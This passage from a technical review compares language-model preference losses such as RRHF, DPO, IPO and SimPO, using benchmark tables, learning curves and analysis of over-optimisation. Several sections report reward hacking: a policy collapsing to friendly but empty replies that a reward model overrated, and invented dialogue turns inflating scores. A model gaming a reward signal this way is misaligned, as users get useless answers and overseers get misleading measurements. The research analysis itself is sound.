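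The dataset's preferred responses scored −1.24 on average and the rejected ones −1.48. Alpaca already scored above the preferred responses, which helps explain why further SFT on them lowered its score. The Alpaca figure for RRHF is the average of three runs, which scored −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05. If the reward model follows Bradley–Terry, the gain of 0.15 from training means people would prefer the new responses only about 54% of the time.

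RRHF scored higher, at −0.96, when the four extra responses came from top-p sampling, which here meant drawing each token at random from the model's probabilities at a temperature of 0.8. Alpaca without RRHF training needed the reward model to pick the best of four responses per question to reach a similar −0.97.

LLaMA's larger gain came with a rise in perplexity from 20.8 to 67.1, compared with 42.5 after PPO. When the extra responses came from ordinary beam search, RRHF's perplexity was only 17.0 and its reward was slightly higher, at −1.27. The responses an RRHF model learns from therefore strongly affect how odd its text becomes.

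Crowd workers compared 100 pairs of responses from the Alpaca versions of RRHF and PPO. RRHF won 27, PPO won 25 and 48 were ties. These results are consistent with equal quality, but the sample is too small to rule out a lead of roughly 15 percentage points for either method. Against the dataset's preferred responses, RRHF won 59, tied 30 and lost 11. Two workers judging the same pair gave the same verdict 57.7% of the time and chose opposite winners about 16% of the time.

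RRHF taught the model to rank responses. The trained model assigned a higher length-corrected log-probability to the dataset's preferred response in 61.75% of test pairs, compared with 45.13% for the original Alpaca and 46.03% after PPO. The reward model's accuracy was 68.49%.

Yuan and colleagues also started from Alpaca and trained a model called Wombat, using ChatGPT's scores to rank five responses to each of about 46,000 prompts. On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 612 in total, against 574 for a version of Alpaca trained to imitate ChatGPT's responses. This is only weak evidence that ranking works better than imitation, because the two models also learned from different sets of responses.

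### Learning the best of the samples

The trained model's reward was usually close to the average reward of the best training response for each prompt. The table shows this for responses generated with beam search, or with diverse beam search where marked.

| Model and training responses | Average of all responses | Average of the best | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, own samples and dataset | −2.26 | −1.26 | −1.27 |
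| Alpaca, own samples and dataset | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, dataset only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca, own samples only (diverse) | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca, second round (diverse) | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Alpaca, third round (diverse) | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

LLaMA shows this most clearly. Its typical training response was poor, but the trained model still matched the best ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore called RRHF a best-of-n learner, meaning that it trains a model to write, in one attempt, about as well as the best of several samples. When they used only the dataset's two responses, all three starting models scored −1.31 after training, so the quality of the samples mattered more than the starting model.

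In the later rounds, each newly trained model supplied the samples for the next, and the pattern weakened. By the third round, the best training responses scored 0.29 higher than the trained model's test responses. Much of this gap arose because the researchers cut invented user turns out of the test responses but not the training responses. Without the cut, the scores were close again. Some of the apparent improvement in the samples therefore came from text that raised the reward model's score without making the responses better. Even so, people judged the second-round model better than the first in 10 of 100 comparisons, worse in none and tied in 90.

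Yuan and colleagues tested whether SFT on the best response is enough to produce a best-of-n learner by removing the ranking loss from the Alpaca run with ordinary beam search. The reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14. Alpaca scored −1.18 before this training, so SFT alone gave only about a quarter of the gain. The drop of 0.11 is larger than the spread of 0.04 across the three repeated runs in the main comparison. An effect this large is easier to explain if the code averaged both terms of the loss over tokens, whereas the published formula averages only the ranking term.

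### RRHF with fresh samples

The most informative test of RRHF's regularisation is a run in which Yuan and colleagues had Alpaca generate new responses during training instead of using a fixed set. They updated the model that generated the responses every 32 steps, and the reward model ranked the new responses. The loss was the same as before, with no reference model.

The average reward rose quickly to 0.34, far above the other Helpful and Harmless runs, and perplexity rose to 63.78. The researchers found that the responses were friendly but had no content: the model thanked the user, said it was glad to help and offered more help. The reward model overrated this kind of answer, and each new set of samples let the policy move further toward it. The loss did not prevent this collapse, so much of what limits such drift in standard RRHF is its use of fixed samples.

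The researchers then subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, with a coefficient of 0.01. A response whose log-probability had risen by 100 since the start of training lost 1 point of reward, which moved it down RRHF's ranking. The average reward fell to −0.86 and perplexity to 19.76. The reward was still higher than PPO or standard RRHF achieved from Alpaca, but the penalty required a reference model and a coefficient to tune, which RRHF was meant to avoid. Online training also took about 30 hours on eight GPUs, while the standard version took four to six hours to train and another four to six to generate its samples.

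Perplexity does not always reveal this kind of collapse. In a smaller experiment on IMDb reviews with GPT-2, online RRHF without a KL penalty reached a sentiment score of 0.990 out of 1, with a perplexity of 32.08, slightly lower than the SFT model's 35.47. But the model ended different reviews with the same sentence, "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone." Because that sentence is fluent, GPT-2 did not assign it a high perplexity. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the sentiment score was 0.635 and perplexity was almost unchanged at 32.09.

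### Why the results cannot rank the methods

The three papers differ in almost everything that affects a score.

| | DPO | IPO | RRHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | GPT-2-large, GPT-J, Pythia-2.8B | None; bandit policies with three or four logits | LLaMA-7B, two versions of Alpaca-7B, GPT-2 |
| Data | Film reviews, Reddit posts, single-turn dialogue | Invented preferences | Multi-turn dialogue, film reviews, Alpaca prompts |
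| Source of training labels | Sentiment classifier or people | Chosen by the researchers | Reward model, sentiment classifier or ChatGPT |
| Main judges | Sentiment classifier, GPT-4, Stanford volunteers | None; probabilities read from the policy | Reward model, crowd workers |

Human comparisons with PPO do not establish that DPO is better than RRHF. People preferred DPO to PPO and found RRHF about equal to PPO, but the two PPO models were different. DPO was compared with a GPT-J summariser and RRHF with a chat model based on Alpaca, and each PPO model had its own reward model and tuning.

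The tasks that the DPO and RRHF papers share also do little to help compare the methods. Both teams used the Helpful and Harmless data, but Rafailov and colleagues reported win rates judged by GPT-4, while Yuan and colleagues reported proxy rewards, and a win rate cannot be converted into a proxy reward. Both teams also trained versions of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. Yuan and colleagues gave their model up to 64 tokens of each review, whereas the DPO prompts had at most eight, and used a different sentiment classifier. They also measured perplexity instead of KL divergence, so their results cannot be plotted on the DPO paper's reward-KL frontier.

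## Independent comparisons, and what released models use

The fairest way to compare preference losses is to train the same model on the same data with each of them. Two groups have done this with DPO, IPO and RRHF, and two more have done it with two of the three. DPO usually does better than RRHF. IPO's ranking varies between studies, and much of the variation comes from how the researchers tuned and evaluated the models.

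### SimPO and its baselines

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared nine losses, one of which was their own. SimPO uses the same length-corrected score s as RRHF but puts it into a logistic loss like DPO's:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β[s(y_w) − s(y_l)] − γ)

SimPO uses no reference model, and γ is a margin that the preferred response has to clear. On one of their base models, Meng and colleagues set β to 2 and γ to 1.6. The two terms balance when s(y_w) leads by 0.8, so that the preferred response's average probability per token is about 2.2 times the rejected one's. In Case A of the earlier worked example, the lead is only 0.4, so SimPO would still push hard to widen it, while RRHF's ranking term is already zero.

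SimPO leaves out the reference model because the finished model generates text without it. After DPO training, the model still gave the rejected response a higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly.

The comparison covered four settings. In the two "Base" settings, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, open models from Mistral AI and Meta, on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, and then trained them on UltraFeedback preferences. The two "Instruct" settings started from the developers' own chat versions of these models. Each chat model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. A ranking model, PairRM, scored them, and the best and worst became the preferred and rejected responses. In a later version of the Llama-3-Instruct setting, a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, chose the pairs.

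Meng and colleagues trained all methods for one pass through the data in batches of 128. They tried four learning rates for each method, along with the settings in this table.

| Method | Settings searched |
| --- | --- |
| RRHF | Weight on the SFT term: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 10 |
| DPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 |
| IPO | τ: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
| SimPO | β: 2, 2.5; γ: 0.3, 0.5, 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 |

If they tried every combination, SimPO had 48 runs to choose from in each setting, RRHF and IPO had 16, and DPO had 12.

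The main results come from two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate adjusts for longer answers' tendency to win. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical questions and compares answers with those of an earlier GPT-4, without adjusting for length. Each cell below gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate and then the Arena-Hard win rate, in per cent.

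| Setting | Before training | RRHF | IPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 / 1.3 | 11.6 / 5.8 | 11.8 / 7.5 | 15.1 / 10.4 | 21.5 / 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 / 12.6 | 25.3 / 18.1 | 20.3 / 16.2 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 / 3.3 | 12.1 / 6.3 | 14.4 / 17.8 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 22.0 / 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 / 22.3 | 31.3 / 26.5 | 35.6 / 30.5 | 40.3 / 32.6 | 44.7 / 33.8 |
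| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM pairs | 26.0 / 22.3 | 37.9 / 28.8 | 46.8 / 36.6 | 48.2 / 35.2 | 53.7 / 36.5 |

DPO beat IPO on AlpacaEval 2 in every row, by between 1.4 and 6.5 points. The standard deviation of each AlpacaEval figure is about one point, so the smallest lead could be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, neither method was consistently better. DPO was clearly ahead on Mistral-Base, IPO was slightly ahead in two rows, and they were level on Mistral-Instruct.

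RRHF improved on the starting model in every setting but was usually the weakest of the three. The exception was Mistral-Instruct, where it beat IPO by five points on AlpacaEval 2 and came close to DPO. The RRHF figures for the Base settings are a little uncertain. For Llama-3-Base, the paper's main table gives RRHF 12.1% on AlpacaEval 2, but a second table gives 10.8%, and the figures for two other methods are also swapped. One of the tables probably has mislabelled rows. RRHF is behind DPO and IPO in that setting with either figure.

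Meng and colleagues also changed RRHF from the method Yuan and colleagues designed. They gave it one pair per prompt, even in the Instruct settings, where five ranked responses were available. And if their code follows the loss they print, the SFT term dominated throughout. For a preferred response of 300 tokens, even the smallest weight they tried, 0.1, makes the SFT term 30 times as strong as the ranking term. A weight of about 0.003 would have balanced the two.

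### What each ingredient contributes

Meng and colleagues separately tested two of the three differences between SimPO and DPO. Removing length normalisation lowered SimPO's AlpacaEval score on Mistral-Base from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model began to write long, repetitive text. Setting the margin to zero lowered the score only to 16.8%.

Adding length normalisation to DPO raised its score from 15.1% to 21.0% on Mistral-Base, almost as high as SimPO's, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Length and preference are strongly linked in UltraFeedback, whereas the preferred and rejected responses that Mistral-Instruct generated were similar in length. Most of SimPO's advantage over DPO on Mistral-Base may therefore come from length normalisation rather than from dropping the reference model, but this explanation doesn't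 work for Mistral-Instruct.

SimPO's results show that a model can do well without a term in its training objective that keeps it close to a reference model. Meng and colleagues found that the model's KL divergence from the reference model stayed reasonably small, which they credited to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large models. They measured the divergence on preferred responses from a held-out set rather than on the model's own outputs, so their figure could miss a drift towards other text. They also warned that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's text degenerates.

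In the same experiment, raising β restrained DPO by lowering its divergence from the reference model, and the effect was sharper than for SimPO. β would lose its influence at the minimum of the loss, but a model that sees each pair once stops well short of that point. On Mistral-Base, however, smaller values of β gave better win rates despite the larger divergence, and Meng and colleagues suggested that staying close to a weak reference model has little value.

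An SFT term, which RRHF relies on, lowered SimPO's win rate considerably. Adding one in the ArmoRM setting cut the AlpacaEval score from 53.7% to 41.4%. (It helped on mathematics.)

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for ORPO, a 2024 method that also combines a pairwise ranking term with an SFT term and uses no reference model. The experiment started from a Llama-3.1-8B model already trained with SFT. ORPO's ranking term alone reached 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. With the SFT term included, ORPO scored 13.4%. Neither this experiment nor the previous one used RRHF, which depends more on its SFT term because its ranking term becomes zero once the order is right. Still, the results make the SFT term a plausible reason for RRHF's low chat scores.

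### RRHF against DPO and PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) mainly wanted to know whether PPO deserved its poor reputation in academic work. They trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data with several methods. They scored the responses with a public OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in the training, and used GPT-4 to compare them with the SFT model's responses.

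| Method | Average reward | Wins against SFT | Ties | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29% | 37% | 34% |
| PRO | 0.529 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53% | 31% | 16% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58% | 29% | 13% |

The SFT model had an average reward of 0.532, so RRHF and PRO did not measurably improve on it. This is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, where people judged RRHF about equal to PPO.

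Xu and colleagues improved PPO by using larger batches, normalising the estimates of how much better than expected each response was, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy. These changes explain part of the gap, but on this dataset they only raised the reward from 0.706 to 0.718, so their plain PPO was already far ahead of RRHF.

The other likely factor is the quality of the responses RRHF learned from. Yuan and colleagues' models ended up only about as good as the best responses in their training data. If Xu and colleagues gave RRHF only the dataset's pairs, as they did for DPO, it had little chance to improve a model that could already write about as well as the preferred responses. DPO can produce better responses than those in its data because it also learns from the contrast between them.

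PPO beat DPO in a comparison on the same data, with 42% wins, 28% ties and 30% losses. The difference was much larger for programming. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on CodeContest, a set of competition problems, and allowed it ten submissions per problem, chosen from 1,000 attempts. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, and the PPO model solved 22.4%. The DPO model, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and produced a lot of meaningless code.

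Xu and colleagues blamed DPO's failures on responses that the preference data do not cover. They tested the idea on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. In one case, DPO raised the probability of a response absent from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO, which penalises divergence on the policy's own samples, kept the probability of such responses low. IPO's loss constrains them no more than DPO's does, as the earlier three-response example showed, but Xu and colleagues did not test IPO.

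### Fresh responses for DPO and IPO

Collecting new responses as the policy changes can narrow the gap between the data and the policy. Xu and colleagues tried this with DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Starting from a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Extra SFT on the dataset's safe responses raised the figure to 71.8%. They then generated new responses with that model, ranked them with a reward model, trained on the ranked responses and repeated the process with each new model as the reference. After one round, 86.7% of the answers were safe. After four rounds, 99.9% were safe, about the same as with PPO, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

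Repeated sampling didn't solve the programming problem. It raised DPO's score on CodeContest from zero to 3.2%, still far below the SFT model.

Training on fresh samples changes IPO's solution. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* defines online IPO, in which the current policy writes both responses and a trained preference model picks the winner. The squared loss and its target stay the same. Offline IPO maximises the chance of beating responses from a fixed source, whereas online IPO compares the policy's responses with each other. The paper proves that the solution to online IPO is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, each optimised to write the preferred response under a KL penalty, so neither policy can do better by changing alone.

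The earlier example shows the effect, with A beating both B and C 55% of the time and B beating C 95% of the time. With τ at 0.1, a uniform reference model and uniform sampling, offline IPO gives B 71% of the probability and A 26%, because B beats C so often. Under online IPO, C becomes rare, so B's wins over it count for less, and the solution gives A about 54%, B 41% and C 5%.

With only two possible responses, online and offline IPO have the same solution, because each response can be compared only with the other. The paper proves that online DPO generally differs from online IPO even in this case. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF solution is a stationary point (a policy at which the expected update is zero) for both online and offline DPO.

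Online IPO needs a preference model and has to sample throughout training, which brings back much of the complexity that offline methods removed. The paper also proposes a compromise, IPO-MD, which samples from a blend of the current policy and the reference model.

### A wider search narrows the gaps

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO but not RRHF, and gave each a similar amount of tuning. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. (They wrote IPO's τ as β.) They also removed ORPO's SFT term and added a β, which ORPO normally lacks.

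DPO, IPO and SimPO performed almost identically on Reddit summaries, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o as the judge. DPO won 91.2% of comparisons, IPO 91.4% and SimPO 91.6%, compared with 35.6% for the SFT model. With 500 summaries per method, the gap between DPO and SimPO is two summaries.

They repeated the comparison on UltraFeedback with three models. On the smallest, again with three billion parameters, the methods showed no clear order. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and on Mistral-7B, pairwise losses did better as a group than pointwise losses. Pairwise losses depend only on the difference between the scores of the two responses, while pointwise losses push each response's score towards its own target. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are all pairwise. On the larger Llama model, a test of all 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four gave a p-value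 of 0.014, the lowest possible, on every measure.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggested that pointwise losses are less efficient because they keep adjusting the absolute scores of pairs the model already ranks correctly, while a pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores and can give more weight to harder pairs. This dependence on the difference alone also allowed both responses to lose probability in Case B of the worked example. It seems to improve chat win rates on these benchmarks, but win rates do not measure how likely the preferred responses have become.

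The Mistral-7B results conflict with those of Meng and colleagues, although both groups fine-tuned the base model on UltraChat and then trained it on UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues found that IPO was well behind DPO and had little more than half of SimPO's score on AlpacaEval 2. In the later study, IPO had the best length-controlled AlpacaEval score of all eight methods, but SimPO still led on Arena-Hard.

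The amount of SFT beforehand also affected how the methods ranked. With only 1–5% of the UltraChat data, DPO and IPO did better than the methods without a reference model. With about 10% or more, every method was within 5% of the score it reached with the full set. Developers with few demonstrations therefore have a reason to keep the reference model, but that reason may not apply to those with many.

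### The baselines in a 2026 paper

In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) proposed another loss without a reference model. It sets a separate margin for each pair, using a classifier trained to tell preferred from rejected responses. They followed the training settings from *SimPO* and compared against the same baselines, again using length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard win rates.

| Setting | RRHF | IPO | DPO | SimPO |
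| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Base | 9.3 / 6.7 | 11.5 / 7.8 | 15.1 / 9.3 | 21.8 / 16.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.0 / 21.8 | 19.8 / 17.0 | 25.4 / 19.1 | 32.8 / 20.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 30.3 / 27.2 | 35.9 / 30.9 | 39.0 / 32.8 | 43.5 / 33.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM pairs | 32.6 / 29.5 | 48.0 / 34.3 | 46.6 / 36.0 | 50.7 / 37.0 |

Most of these figures are within two points of Meng and colleagues'. Because the training recipe is the same, the agreement mainly confirms that the recipe and the judging are repeatable. It is weak evidence on whether a different search would have helped IPO or RRHF.

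Two small changes in ranking still show how close some of the methods are. On Mistral-Instruct, RRHF is now slightly ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 as well as on Arena-Hard. With the ArmoRM pairs, IPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but trails it on Arena-Hard, whereas Meng and colleagues found the opposite on both benchmarks.

The RRHF figure for the ArmoRM pairs looks doubtful. It is more than five points below the figure in *SimPO*, and on each of five measures RRHF's result is within 0.1 of that for SLiC-HF, the other 2023 method with a hinge loss. Two separately trained models would rarely match so closely, so Jang and colleagues may have scored the same model twice.

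### Why the order changes

The search ranges in *SimPO* were less even than they look, because β and τ are on different scales. IPO's settings gave target gaps of 50, 5, 1 and 0.5. By the quadratic approximation described earlier, DPO's settings pull the gap towards 200, 40 and 20. Three of IPO's four settings therefore corresponded to far smaller changes than any of DPO's, and none restrained the model as weakly as DPO's weakest setting. This could have hurt IPO's results considerably on Mistral-Base, where weak restraint worked best. The wider search by Gorbatovski and colleagues may be why IPO did so much better in their study, though the two groups' SFT stages also used different learning rates.

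Implementation matters at least as much for IPO. The published loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, but code can average them instead. If both responses have 300 tokens and τ is 0.1, the summed version has a target gap of 5, while the averaged version has a target of 5 per token, or 1,500 in total. To get the same target from both, τ must be 300 times as large in the averaged version. In a 2024 comparison by Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for preference training, IPO's standing reportedly changed when the developers averaged the log-probabilities instead of summing them. A poor score for IPO may therefore reflect a τ chosen for one version but used in the other.

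DPO is less fragile in this respect only because most implementations sum the token log-probabilities. Averaging them instead gives length-normalised DPO, which raised win rates for one Mistral model and lowered them for the other.

How the judging handles answer length can also decide a comparison. With the ArmoRM pairs, DPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 47.5% and IPO's was 42.4%. DPO's answers were 9% longer on average, and correcting for length cut its lead from 5.1 points to 1.4. Arena-Hard makes no such correction, and on Mistral-Instruct, IPO got the same score as DPO with answers that were 43% longer. Meng and colleagues suspected that Arena-Hard favours longer answers, because another method with very long answers also did unusually well on it.

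Some benchmarks barely separate the methods. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and a judge model scores each answer out of 10. With GPT-4 as the judge, the IPO version of Llama-3-Instruct scored 8.3, the highest of the nine methods, while the DPO version scored 8.0 and the model before training scored 8.1. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DPO, IPO and SimPO all scored 7.0. Someone using only the GPT-4 scores would have concluded that IPO was the best method and that DPO didn't help.

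Better data can also shrink the differences between methods. Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM raised DPO's AlpacaEval score by 7.9 points and IPO's by 11.2. Both gains were larger than the gap between the two methods in either version. But RRHF gained 6.6 points and fell further behind.

### What released models use

Open models that use an offline preference loss usually use DPO, but it did not catch on immediately. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and that most open models described as aligned had only been through SFT. Researchers did not find data and settings that made DPO work until about the autumn. Two open chat models released at that time, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then prompted a lot of research on variants of the method.

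Later developers kept DPO but changed parts of it. Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, used DPO with an extra likelihood term on the preferred response, which counteracts the fall in that response's probability that DPO alone permits. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, used length-normalised DPO. The controlled experiments above support neither change in general. Length normalisation helped DPO when length and preference were linked in the data, and the likelihood terms in SimPO and ORPO lowered their chat scores. A developer may still want a likelihood term to protect other abilities, or may give it a much smaller weight.

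This record shows that DPO can produce a good model at a scale that no academic comparison has matched. It doesn't show that DPO is better than IPO or RRHF, because each released model comes from one recipe, and outsiders can't see how the same recipe would have done with another loss. The quality of the SFT model and the preference data can easily matter more than the loss, as the change of reward model in *SimPO* showed.

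Developers also choose methods for reasons other than the quality of the result. Wolfe, in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, attributes DPO's spread to both performance and practicality, and its wide use doesn't show how much each contributed. DPO also came out before IPO. By the time a competitor appeared, there were public recipes for DPO with known settings, and each new model that used them made it easier for the next team to choose DPO.

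Which method appears most widely used can also depend on which products are counted. Xu and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that DPO led many academic benchmarks, while the most successful chat products of the time, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO.

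## What happens as training goes on

Most of the scores so far come from the final model of each run. Checkpoints saved during training can show when a method stops improving and whether it then gets worse.

The original papers on DPO and RRHF include short learning curves. In the DPO paper's dialogue experiment, the win rate peaked early in training and then dipped slightly. RRHF took longer, with the loss and average reward settling during the last of three epochs (passes through the data), between steps 2,400 and 3,600. GPT-4 judged the DPO responses, but the RRHF rewards came from the same reward model that had ranked the training responses. In the online run, that model gave high scores to friendly replies with no content, so a steady score from it does not rule out a fall in quality.

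### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed learning curves. The team, which includes some of DPO's developers, trained Pythia models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. After SFT, they trained each model for one epoch on about 92,000 preference pairs. They tried DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC, each with seven values of β. They measured KL divergence at the end of the epoch and at four earlier checkpoints, and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the model's summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

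For all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then peaked and fell. PPO shows the same pattern when it over-optimises a reward model, but these three methods have no separate reward model to exploit.

With small values of β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best in the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse while KL divergence kept rising. A quarter of the epoch is about 180 steps at the batch size of 128, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150, so many runs peaked soon after the learning rate reached its full value.

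Rafailov and colleagues plot the later fall but do not quantify it. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small dip between two checkpoints could be chance. The evidence for a real decline is that it recurred across losses and model sizes. DPO and SLiC also over-optimised when the researchers trained Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the Helpful and Harmless data.

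The largest of the three models was the least prone to over-optimisation. Under the same settings, the smallest moved much further from its reference model, over-optimised almost immediately and produced worse summaries than the other two.

IPO also degraded less than DPO. It generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β, and its largest model showed little or no over-optimisation. Part of the difference in KL divergence arises because the same β gives IPO a target gap half the size of DPO's. The gap is 1/β in this version of IPO and 2/β for DPO under the quadratic approximation described earlier. The plots of win rate against KL divergence avoid this problem because they compare policies at the same distance from the reference model.

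These results partly support Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' prediction that IPO's finite target would prevent overfitting. IPO did overfit less, but the smaller models trained with it still over-optimised, and KL divergence under IPO kept rising during the epoch. SLiC performed much like DPO, even though its loss here, max(0, 1 − βh), stops widening the gap once it reaches 1/β, which is also IPO's target. IPO may do better because it narrows the gap again when a pair overshoots the target, which SLiC does not do, but the experiment did not isolate this difference.

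Final KL divergence clearly depended on β for every loss, including DPO's, which agrees with Meng and colleagues' results.

The experiments did not include RRHF, and nobody appears to have published a comparable curve for it. Of the three objectives tested, SLiC is the closest to RRHF because of its hinge loss, but its results are a poor guide to RRHF because it uses a margin and a reference model, which RRHF does not.

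### The shape of the curve

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a formula for over-optimisation in ordinary RLHF. It gives the true reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 win rates in place of the true reward and found that the formula also fitted direct methods.

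The curve peaks where its slope, a − b log d − b, is zero. If d* is the distance at the peak, log d* = a/b − 1. Substituting this into the formula removes both constants:

R(d)/R(d*) = (d/d*) · [1 − log(d/d*)]

The constants therefore set the position and height of the peak, but the curve around it always has the same shape. R is zero at the starting point, so it is easiest to read as the gain over the reference model.

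| KL divergence, relative to its value at the peak | Share of the peak gain |
| --- | --- |
| One quarter | 85% |
| Equal | 100% |
| 2.25 times | 89% |
| 4 times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

On this curve, stopping at a quarter of the best KL divergence still gets most of the maximum gain, while training on to four times the best divergence loses over a third of it.

Win rates clearly rise and then fall with distance, but the exact formula is less certain. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. The data are not enough to determine how steeply win rates fall far beyond the peak.

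### What the policy learns to exploit

In DPO, the policy defines an implicit reward for every possible response, so it is a kind of reward model. Training fits that reward only to the responses in the dataset. A high implicit reward means that a response has become more likely, so if the reward is too high for some other text, the policy already produces that text too often.

The implicit reward can give too much weight to features such as length. Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses from their DPO models and tested how well length alone predicted each response's log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Length explained more of the variation in weaker models and in runs that stayed closer to the reference model. They suggested that a policy relies on the simplest patterns in the data when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model.

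Adding a length penalty to DPO did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Win rates still rose and then fell, and over-optimisation may even have become worse. The penalised model did better once the comparison accounted for length, but at low KL divergence it did worse than ordinary DPO.

### Where the probability goes

In Case B of the earlier worked example, the preferred response became 148 times less likely while the DPO and IPO losses improved. Researchers have repeatedly seen this likelihood displacement in real models, but they disagree about how much it matters.

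Rafailov and colleagues argued that some decline is to be expected. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble its own samples. For samples from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is

average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average falls below zero whenever the policy differs from the reference model. The preferred responses should therefore become less likely on average even if training goes well. The argument is approximate because no reference model reproduces the preferred responses perfectly.

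They then plotted win rates against the size of this decline on held-out data. Win rates first rose as the preferred responses became less likely, and fell only after the decline passed a certain point. A moderate fall in likelihood can therefore accompany better summaries, and the researchers considered it necessary for improvement.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) named *3D-Properties* after three effects they attribute to DPO: the probability of rejected responses drops drastically, the push to make preferred responses more likely degrades, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset.

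An experiment demonstrated the effects with a small neural network, four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the preference data. The network initially gave each of the first eight a probability of 0.12 and each unseen response about 0.02. DPO first raised the preferred responses and lowered the rejected ones, as intended. As training continued, the preferred responses also lost probability, and the unseen responses gained it. The run lasted 2,000 epochs, far longer than language models are normally trained.

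Their explanation starts from the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to each response's probability. The two gradients have the ratio

(∂L/∂π(y_l)) / (∂L/∂π(y_w)) = −π(y_w)/π(y_l)

If the preferred response is 1,000 times as likely as the rejected one, the gradient for the rejected response is 1,000 times as large as the gradient for the preferred one. When β is below 1 and the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit while the preferred response's gradient shrinks to zero.

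This overstates the imbalance, because a language model's loss uses log-probabilities. Measured in log-probabilities, DPO pushes the two responses equally hard in opposite directions, as the coefficients derived earlier show. The same ratio would hold for IPO, or any other loss that depends only on h. Yan and colleagues acknowledged part of this in an appendix, where they found the gradients for individual tokens were of similar size.

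A log-probability cannot rise above zero, but it can fall indefinitely. A preferred response that starts at −20 can therefore gain at most 20. DPO can keep reducing its loss by making the rejected response less likely, long after the preferred one has little left to gain.

The probability of the preferred response can fall as well, because both responses' probabilities depend on the same parameters. The two responses answer the same prompt and often contain similar phrases, so an update that makes one less likely can affect the other. If they begin with exactly the same words, those words cancel out of h and contribute no gradient. The interference comes from similar text after the responses first differ.

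IPO can have the same problem. In another small experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to choose paths through a tree, with three options at each step. They fine-tuned it on three paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. At β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, often to only a few of them. Repeated DPO runs moved the probability to different paths, as expected when a loss has many equally good solutions.

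### Displacement in language models

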